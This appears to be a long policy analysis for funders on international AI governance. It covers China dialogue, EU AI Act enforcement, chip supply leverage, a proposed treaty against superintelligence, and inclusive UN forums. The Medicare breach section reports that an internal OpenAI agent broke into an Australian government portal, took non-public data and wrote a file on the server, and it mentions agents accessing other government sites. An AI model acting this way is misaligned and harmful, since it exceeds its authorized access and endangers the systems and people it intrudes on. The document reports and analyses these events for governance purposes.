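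Chinese participants face the most risk. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security. A researcher who shared unpublished results about a Chinese model's ability to attack networks might break that law, while the foreign host would face no consequences. Organisers should let Chinese participants decide what goes into the notes and whether their names appear, and should not press them for confidential results. Funders also shouldn't boast of having influenced Beijing, because the claim could ruin the career of whoever brought the idea there.

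This secrecy makes it harder for the funder to evaluate its grants. Someone who has changed a minister's mind has good reason to keep quiet, and someone without influence can safely exaggerate. Private interviews a year or two later with people who did not receive the grant would be more informative than a grantee's annual report.

Chinese officials may distrust outside funding whatever the project. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media commentary claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. It would help if the funders of scientific exchanges did not also pay for campaigns to tighten chip controls.

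### Shared concern or diplomatic standing

Optimists believe that influential people in China share the concern about catastrophe and are gradually changing policy. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Chinese institutions also kept working on safety during the two-year freeze in talks with Washington, when they had no official dialogue in which to impress the Americans. The Shanghai framework and the second TC260 framework both appeared in that period. However, Chinese institutions were still talking to other governments, and both documents were voluntary.

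Sceptics think Beijing joins talks to gain standing but acts on domestic priorities. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with strong pressure through export controls would change its calculations. The sceptics can point to Geneva and to an association with no visible staff. But even if China negotiated about chips in bad faith, its regulators might still care about a model that could help someone attack Chinese hospitals. The pressure McGuire proposes could also make technical exchange harder by confirming Chinese suspicions of a blockade.

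Both accounts can be partly right, because sincere experts may be advising leaders who accept safety measures only when they require little sacrifice. The most informative evidence would therefore be a measure that required China or one of its companies to give something up.

| Observation | Why it would support the optimists | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator requires tests for hacking or biological abilities before release | The tests could delay or block a Chinese product | China already requires checks on political content |
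| A developer withholds a finished model's weights and gives safety reasons | The developer gives up users and reputation | Commercial motives or China's new AI export controls could lead to the same decision |
| Beijing tells Washington about a serious incident with a Chinese model | The report would embarrass a Chinese company | Officials might report a trivial case for show |
| The association gets its own budget and staff to test models | Diplomacy alone would not require them | The staff might test only for political content |
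| Binding safety work continues after talks with Washington break down | China would gain little diplomatic credit for it | Officials may simply be finishing earlier plans |

Some of these would take years, so a funder should decide in advance how much a year without them should change its view. Suppose the funder thinks the optimists and the sceptics are equally likely to be right. It gives a binding test for dangerous abilities a 30 per cent chance of appearing within a year if the optimists are right and a 10 per cent chance if the sceptics are. If the test appears, the probability that the optimists are right rises to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent. If it does not, the probability falls only to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.90), or about 44 per cent. On these invented figures, one year without a binding test is a poor reason to abandon a dialogue, but the funder should still ask whether the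 dialogue has produced anything that a Chinese regulator or laboratory uses.

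## Test whether other jurisdictions can change what frontier developers do

Most governments have no authority over the places where American and Chinese companies train their models. They may still have extraterritorial leverage, which is the power to change what a developer based abroad does.

A government outside the frontier states can try to influence a developer by making safety a condition of selling in its market. This works if the developer would lose more by leaving than by complying, and if officials can tell whether it has complied. The government can also withhold something the developer needs, such as chipmaking machines, as long as no other country can supply it and the government can withstand the retaliation. Or it can impose legal or political consequences when a developer's system does harm on its territory. For that, it has to discover the harm, trace it to the developer,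 and have laws or public opinion that matter to the developer.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is the most developed attempt to use market access to influence developers. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

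The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter addresses the risks of cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. Each signatory writes a safety framework, sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally brings in outside evaluators. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but has to show the AI Office how it does so.

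OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first published list of signatories included no major Chinese developer, which is a serious gap because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 1.5 billion. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026,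 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Act's coverage of unreleased models is less clear. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's guidelines apply the duty to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. A developer could therefore challenge the Commission's authority to ask about an internal research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

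### When a company applies one rule everywhere

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in other countries because that suits them, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law.

The de facto form is more likely when the market is attractive, the rules are strict, the regulator can enforce them and business can't easily move elsewhere. It also depends on what it would cost to keep a separate European version. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that this cost is higher the earlier in development the two versions have to diverge.

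The invented figures below show how a company might respond to four rules, assuming it would lose 3 billion euros in profit by withholding the model from the EU.

| Rule | Cost of following it worldwide | Cost of following it only in the EU | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model differently | €200 million | €1 billion, because the company must train a second model | Follow it worldwide |
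| Label AI-generated text | €300 million | €20 million | Follow it only in the EU |
| Wait six months before release | €5 billion | €500 million | Release late in the EU |
| Publish the training methods | €6 billion | €6 billion, because rivals everywhere can read them | Withhold the model from the EU |

A company can also ignore the rule and risk a fine. If the maximum fine is 1.5 billion euros and the company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying it, the expected cost is 150 million, less than the 200 million it would cost to train the model differently. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost is 750 million, so complying is cheaper. Hiring more evaluators in Brussels could change a developer's decision by raising the chance of a fine, without any change to the law. The power to restrict access also helps, because it puts the whole 3 billion at risk.

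Developers have already changed some products for European users and withheld others. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI suspended the service there for about a month. OpenAI restored it with an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal (image and text) Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

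For catastrophic risk, the rule on waiting is the most worrying of the four, because a developer can delay release only in Europe while releasing the model immediately elsewhere and continuing to train its successor. Rules on training and testing are better targets for European advocates, because a developer that tests a model to comply with EU rules has also tested the model it sells in the United States.

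### What the AI Office has obtained so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. By early November, it was analysing their answers.

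On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe, and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

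The Act has given European officials some information they might not otherwise have received. But there is still no clear public case of the AI Office making a developer change a training run or postpone a release. Companies' published safety frameworks are weak evidence of European influence, because several companies had them before the code existed and California now also requires large developers to publish plans.

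Outside testing would be a better place to look for an effect. A researcher could list the models from each company that independent experts tested before August 2025 and those they tested afterwards, then ask the testers what prompted any change. If a company first admitted outside testers just after a request from the EU, and had no recent incident of its own, the request would be the most likely cause.

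### What chip suppliers could withhold

Four middle powers have companies that AI developers would struggle to replace.

| Country | What its companies supply | How soon a cut-off would be felt | Main cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which no other company makes | Slowly for new machines, sooner if ASML also stopped servicing old ones | Lost sales and American retaliation |
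| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Within months | Damage to its main export industry and to its security ties with the United States |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and specialised chemicals | Within months for chemicals, slowly for equipment | Customers who develop other suppliers |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Within months | Lost sales, partly to the American company Micron |

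None of these cut-offs would stop a training run in progress, because installed chips keep working. They would also affect careful and careless developers alike, along with many companies outside frontier AI. Cutting off supply is therefore a poor way to enforce a detailed demand, such as better monitoring of test agents at one company.

The holders have reason to hesitate before using their leverage, because doing so can push customers to find alternatives. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in making chips and displays. South Korean companies and their government responded by developing domestic and foreign alternatives, which made them less dependent on Japan. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

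ASML's experience with American export controls is also discouraging. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj argues that the company's monopoly gave Europe almost no leverage over the United States and attracted more American pressure. The United States could retaliate through security guarantees, the financial system and trade. It can also obstruct production of ASML's machines, because they contain American technology, including light sources from California.

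guywj still thinks that several countries acting together might succeed where the Netherlands did not. The suggested coalition, which comes from an article by Judith Dada in the Economist, would combine Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. One country's monopoly is physically enough to stop production of the most advanced chips, so the main benefit of adding members would be to spread the retaliation.

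That coalition would bargain for access to American models rather than for safer ones. Washington could grant access without asking any developer to change its training. If a coalition also demanded safety tests and Washington offered to meet only one of the two demands, the coalition would have to choose, and its members' voters and companies would probably prefer access.

### The Medicare breach

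Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government website. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then took both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

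Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
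| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the security flaw exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI therefore did not disclose the breach for at least 29 days after recording it. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to the prime minister's office. A reporting law can address OpenAI's delay, but to fix its own, the government needs a staffed contact point and clear instructions on whom to alert, including at night. Almost any government could afford that, whether or not it can influence developers.

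The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. A government that relies on developers to report harm has little leverage over a developer that doesn't report it.

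Australian politicians could at least embarrass OpenAI. A Senate inquiry asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026)). On 6 October a separate joint parliamentary committee held a hearing in Sydney. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). Kwon said OpenAI had waited for more facts, and had learned that it was better to share partial information early. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents.

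OpenAI appears to have changed its conduct as a result. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, shortly before the hearing. Kwon presented faster notice as a lesson from the Medicare case, so Australian pressure probably contributed. He also announced that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, but that change is harder to credit to Australia. The Hugging Face attack had already given the company a strong reason to make it, and had prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach.

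Most of the legal consequences are still only planned. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). It is also unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026).

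On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review. It promised a new AI safety regulator and legislation in 2027. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to keep security controls in place throughout development, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly, with financial penalties for breaches.

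CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* stated that Australia would make reporting mandatory. But the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out. The review also recommends only considering a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent one's own AI model from causing harm. Ministers have gone further than the review on reporting, but no bill has reached parliament yet.

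OpenAI told the hearing that it would support mandatory reporting, so the case is good evidence that a middle power can speed up a change a developer is willing to make. It doesn't yet show that Australia could force a change on a developer that objected.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers use their leverage much more forcefully, by signing a treaty to stop any state, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

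The proposal rests on several assumptions. One is that superintelligence could cause human extinction or give a single state permanent dominance. Another is that whoever first automates AI research gains a lead that only grows, so rivals can't settle into a stable balance as nuclear powers did. Middle powers can't win such a race, and allying with a superpower would leave their survival dependent on its competence and goodwill. The plan also needs the superpowers to respond to economic pressure. It has these steps:

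1. Countries sign the treaty, which takes effect once they represent at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
3. Members agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. They impose the penalties together, starting with tighter export controls and rising through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
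4. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As more countries join, staying outside becomes more costly. Eventually one superpower joins to put pressure on the other, and both accept a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence.

The verification system could follow *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The middle-power treaty is meant to get reluctant states to join an agreement like this.

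The entry threshold is harder to meet than it looks. The European Union and Japan together have about a fifth of the world's GDP at market exchange rates but only about 7 per cent of its people, so the treaty would also have to include India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. India was among the countries that sought access to Mythos Preview in 2026, but the treaty would require it to restrict imports of American AI services.

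Those import restrictions would hurt members from the start, as hospitals, companies and cyber defenders lost access to the best models. Washington could then offer one member an exemption in return for leaving. If ten members were essential and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of resisting, the chance that all ten would resist is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). At 90 per cent each, it falls to 35 per cent. Real decisions would not be independent, because one departure would encourage others and a strong public commitment might keep members from leaving.

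Timing is another weakness, acknowledged in the proposal. Trade pressure might be enough early on, but a superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring total victory might accept even complete isolation for a while. Members would then have only the more extreme measures left. A threat of force against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

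### Leicht's objections and the replies

Leicht credits the proposal for openly stating how much force middle powers would need to stop frontier development, but he thinks this shows why they won't do it. The plan offers no way to back down and rewards any member that defects, and the members would have very different politics. His advice that middle powers concentrate on their own resilience and strategy follows from a broader case against leverage, parts of which can now be tested against some evidence.

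Leicht argues first that European enforcement will fail as soon as it becomes a real burden, because developers can ask the American government for help. He considers the code's safety chapter a good tool, but doubts that its transparency rules add enough to California's to have been worth the effort. He wrote in January 2026, before the fining powers took effect, and pointed to repeated delays. In July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the general-purpose duties kept their dates, and the AI Office used its powers within a month. However, requests for information are easy to answer, and Leicht's prediction concerns burdensome demands, which the AI Office has not publicly made.

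American retaliation is plausible, but the prospect of it does not always deter other countries. In late 2026 Australia passed an online safety law with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, even though the American ambassador had said it would disproportionately affect American companies (Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*). The law concerns social media and other online services, so it is little evidence of what Washington would do to protect a frontier developer, but it shows that an American ally can legislate despite an American objection. A country that kept an AI rule after the United States had imposed a tariff over it would be stronger evidence.

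Leicht also expects market leverage to weaken each time governments use it. Technical officials could agree on early rules before politicians paid much attention, but AI is now a major political issue and Washington watches foreign regulators closely. The Medicare case partly contradicts him, because public attention made it easier for Australian ministers to promise strict rules, and OpenAI responded with an apology and support for reporting. But Australian voters were angry about a breach of their own health system, and they might care much less about a risk inside a Californian laboratory.

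The hardest claim to test is that this work harms safety advocates in Washington. Leicht says American opponents accuse these advocates of importing European ideas, and that openly discussing foreign pressure on the United States has made treaties harder to get. He warns that a prominent campaign for the middle-power treaty would look like an attempt to regulate American business without the consent of American voters. But he names no bill that failed for this reason, and some of the damage he describes has not happened yet. A funder could ask congressional staff from both parties whether they associate particular American groups with European regulation, and whether those groups have lost a meeting or a vote because of it.

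In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj responds to a later essay by Leicht, which estimates that building a frontier developer outside the United States would cost a coalition $500 billion. guywj argues that nobody has seriously tried pooling leverage, and that trying this first would cost far less. A coalition that held together might get access to frontier AI without building a rival developer. If it broke up, its members would learn, before spending the $500 billion, that the larger project would probably have broken up too.

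This is a good argument for trying a coalition before building a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the coalition would hold together. guywj accepts that the United States might get allies to abandon it one by one. A failed attempt might also do harm if it provoked tariffs or convinced other governments that cooperation was hopeless.

Leicht himself leaves open a slower option, in which middle powers first become strong and might then one day influence frontier development again. Forethought suggests they could do this without their own frontier developers, by building factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors that advanced AI will need. Such investment takes years to give a government any influence, so a funder who expects the decisive events by 2028 should give this option little weight.

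### Putting a proposal to the test

Suppose an Australian group asks for $400,000 to help officials and members of parliament write the new rules on independent evaluation. The funder should first ask what a developer would lose by refusing. The government has not set the penalties, but Australia's online safety law allows fines of 109 million Australian dollars or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion US dollars, the fixed sum is about 0.14 per cent of turnover, so an AI law with only a fixed fine would hardly matter to a frontier developer.

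The developer would also have to believe the threat. Australia has defied an American objection before, but its government wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects to gain influence over them. A minister negotiating with a company for a data centre may not want to fine it. The government would also need qualified evaluators, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where it will find them. The grant might do more good if it paid to train some.

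The funder should then work out who would be harmed if the developer refused to comply. Australian businesses would lose access to a model, and exporters could face American tariffs, while the advocates who proposed the rule would lose nothing. Ministers may drop the rule at the first complaint if they have not warned those businesses and exporters.

Finally, a developer could avoid the rule by refusing access and no longer selling in Australia. The joint parliamentary committee's final report recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. But an Australian evaluator can't enter a Californian office without the company's agreement. The company's withdrawal from the market would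 not protect Australians from the kind of incident that prompted the law, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on a model that nobody could buy. The group could use its grant to draft a duty for developers to report any intrusion into an Australian network, whether or not they sell anything in the country.

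## Weigh legitimacy and the need for wide agreement

A country may have a good claim to help write the rules for frontier developers even if it has no leverage over them. Australians, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that broke into their Medicare website. People who want more states included make four different arguments, and often use evidence for one to support another.

| Argument | Claim | What would have to be true |
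|---|---|---|
| Consent | People exposed to a risk should have a say in it | Their governments speak for them, and giving those governments a say doesn't block protection that the people need |
| Compliance | States obey rules better if they helped write them | The states whose obedience matters are now left out, and taking part would change what they do |
| Coverage | Wide membership leaves developers nowhere to escape the rules | Developers could find chips, power and staff in a country outside the agreement |
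| Knowledge | People in other states see risks that frontier states miss | The risks are serious, developers don't already know about them, and someone will act on the information |

The argument from consent is moral, so it can hold even if including more states does nothing to reduce the risk. A funder who only wants to prevent deaths has no reason to value consent beyond its effect on deaths. One who does value consent for its own sake has to decide whether to support giving states a seat, a vote or a veto, because a single veto could deny everyone else protection. Some governments don't represent their people, so giving the government a seat may give the people no say.

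The compliance argument is hard to test, because states that help write a rule usually end up with one they would have followed anyway. Coverage depends more on members' computing power than on how many members there are. The two frontier states already have most of the computing power, so adding one more state with large data centres may do more than adding 50 states with none. The knowledge argument doesn't require a treaty, since a developer can hire testers in Lagos.

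### The view from Nigeria and the Global Majority

An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, who runs AI safety and governance courses for researchers and officials, relies mainly on the knowledge argument. Developers train models largely on Western text and Western raters' judgements. While building language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin, the organiser found that AI systems often misread how West Africans express mental distress. The organiser also warns that African officials attend international AI negotiations with little technical support, and that governments with weak institutions are already adopting AI surveillance.

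A chatbot that misreads distress can seriously harm a patient, but that harm is far smaller than a global catastrophe. Language matters more directly to catastrophic risk if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa, which Hausa-speaking testers could check within weeks. The warning about surveillance concerns concentration of power, and judging the size of that danger would require evidence from particular governments.

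Many governments outside the frontier states worry that safety rules would delay the benefits of AI. The Brookings commentary *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that lasting innovation depends on safety. It uses "Global Majority" to mean mostly emerging economies. It cites the success of M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service that people adopted widely because they trusted its security. It also cites the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, and blames such failures on ignoring local risks.

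The commentary's best evidence on exposure comes from Costa Rica, where a ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of a year's GDP. Its estimate that cybercrime cost Africa 10 per cent of GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion, is unreliable, because 10 per cent of Africa's GDP is more than 50 times that amount. The examples support spending on safety within these countries, but they give little support to the coverage argument because none of them shows a small state making a frontier model safer.

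### What 327 policy documents contain

The broadest evidence on what these governments want is *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a Cambridge study of official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024. It covers 72 documents from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a language model to help with a first sorting by theme, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them.

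All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education and skills, work, gender equality and climate policy. Catastrophic risk was not among them. The bodies often sought the same result by different means, which the study calls functional equivalence. To reduce bias in algorithms, for example, APEC used trial schemes supervised by regulators, while the African Union promised datasets that reflect African cultures.

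An international safety agreement could likewise require a result, such as reporting a serious incident within two days, and let each region choose its own law or standard to achieve it. But functional equivalence is harder to accept when one member's weak safeguards can endanger the others. Countries can reduce bias in different ways without harming each other, but a country that screens DNA orders badly may let an attacker harm its neighbours.

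The study provides less evidence about recipient states than it suggests. APEC and the G20, which both include the United States and China, supplied 143 of the 327 documents. The claim that the global majority accounts for 62 per cent of world GDP uses APEC's total, which also includes both frontier states. Official documents show what governments were willing to write together. These were all written before the agent incidents of 2026, and a health minister whose hospitals have just lost their records might now rank the risks differently.

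### What the inclusive forums have produced

Several recent forums were open to far more countries than the early AI safety summits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations backed the declaration from India's summit. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. China's World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 founding members, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

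| Initiative | Who took part | Text | Money committed | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people, but no governments | An appeal for a binding agreement by the end of 2026 | None | No clear public case |
| India summit, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States and China | A non-binding declaration | None in the declaration | No clear public case |
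| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | 40 experts | A preliminary report | None, since it only advises | No clear public case |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries | A summary by the two co-chairs | A call for investment, but no sum | No clear public case |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, mostly African and Asian | A founding agreement | No sum announced | Too early to judge |

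*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that the Indian declaration covers subjects including access to AI resources, economic growth and science. One of its seven pillars is secure and trusted AI, which the declaration presents as a foundation for public trust and economic benefit. Fortune (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments, and its headline put the investment at $200 billion. That money was for building and using AI, so a funder should not count it as spending on safety.

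The UN panel was much more direct about danger. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, warned that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his warning from the press release of 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva.

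In the governments' discussions, however, the co-chairs of the Dialogue identified four areas of emerging agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The list does not mention catastrophic risk or frontier models.

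The more than 1,500 submissions that organisations and individuals sent before the meeting help explain the difference. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). People who chose to write in may not be typical, but a safety proposal that also offers trained staff and computing power to ministries will probably find more support in this forum than a warning alone.

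The call for red lines asked governments to agree on limits that no AI system or developer may cross. Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate who now co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio, announced it at the UN in September 2025. The UN's timetable runs past the call's deadline. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to seek common understandings on AI governance priorities in time for a UN review that September. Advocates who want the red lines included in those understandings have until then to persuade governments.

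China has centred its AI diplomacy on capacity-building. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on it with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi presented its creation as a response to the Global South (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). According to the news site Arab48, ten founding members are African, 12 are Asian, and the others include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba.

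The founding agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but the announcements don't mention a safety programme. The organisation could eventually matter for safety because many of the best open-weight models come from its host country, China. A member such as Indonesia could ask for tests of those models before its hospitals and banks install them. If the organisation only trains officials to use Chinese AI, it will spread the technology without making it safer. Its first budget and staff list should show which is more likely.

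### Whether more members mean weaker safety language

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) says that the inclusiveness that makes a UN forum legitimate also makes agreement harder. If every state must agree and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking a strong clause, the clause has a 75 per cent chance of surviving among 28 states (0.99^28) but only a 19 per cent chance among 163 (0.99^163). Real states don't decide independently. Majority voting would prevent any single state from blocking the clause, but outvoted states may ignore the result.

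The summits seem to fit this pattern. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, produced a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI endorsed by 28 countries and the European Union. The Delhi declaration had three times as many supporters and much milder language. But the American government also changed between the two summits, and the new one wanted the milder language. In Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios welcomed the change in the summits' name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact". So one frontier state may be as responsible for the loss of safety language as the dozens of countries that joined.

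Kratsios also said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He had told the UN Security Council much the same in September 2025. In June 2026 another American official offered partner countries a Declaration on AI Opportunity instead (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

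American opposition makes it very unlikely that a UN body will soon control AI training in California, but narrower arrangements are still possible. The same administration endorsed the Delhi declaration and agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, so it seems to object more to central authority than to joint agreements in general. A funder could propose a shared form for reporting incidents or a list of national contacts without asking Washington to accept an international regulator.

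The United States and China are now competing for the support of many of the same countries, so a group that works with one side's initiative may lose credibility with the other. Regional bodies offer some protection against this. ASEAN, for example, works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time.

### Starting with the United States and China

An agreement between the two frontier states would cover most frontier development without the delay of a global negotiation. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, thinks the two countries' shared interest in survival could make such an agreement possible. He also supports a light global compact on extreme AI risk, with common definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together.

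Other specialists would limit even the bilateral talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms control deal, and they would exclude open-source policy. Excluding it might make the talks easier to sustain, but the talks would then do little about open-weight models, the main way dangerous abilities reach everyone else.

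Franklin (2026) supports the opposite order, in which middle powers first agree on safety rules, then draw China in, and an American administration after 2028 joins rules that the other major players already follow. The 20 national leaders who signed the Finnish president's call have started on the first step. Franklin admits that the plan relies on hope. It is also slow, because the next American president takes office in January 2029, later than some forecast dates for an automated coder.

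### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows

Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent for letting a few states agree first. In 1958 Ireland began asking the UN to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously backed a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting. In August 1967 they gave identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva whose members also included Nigeria, India, Mexico and Sweden.

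States without nuclear weapons then won important changes. The final treaty obliged its members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and set an initial term of 25 years instead of an indefinite one. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. The treaty now has about 190 members.

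The superpowers could therefore settle the main terms before most of the world joined, and the treaty was useful even without two nuclear powers. But smaller states had proposed the idea and changed the text, so the treaty was more than a private deal that others later accepted.

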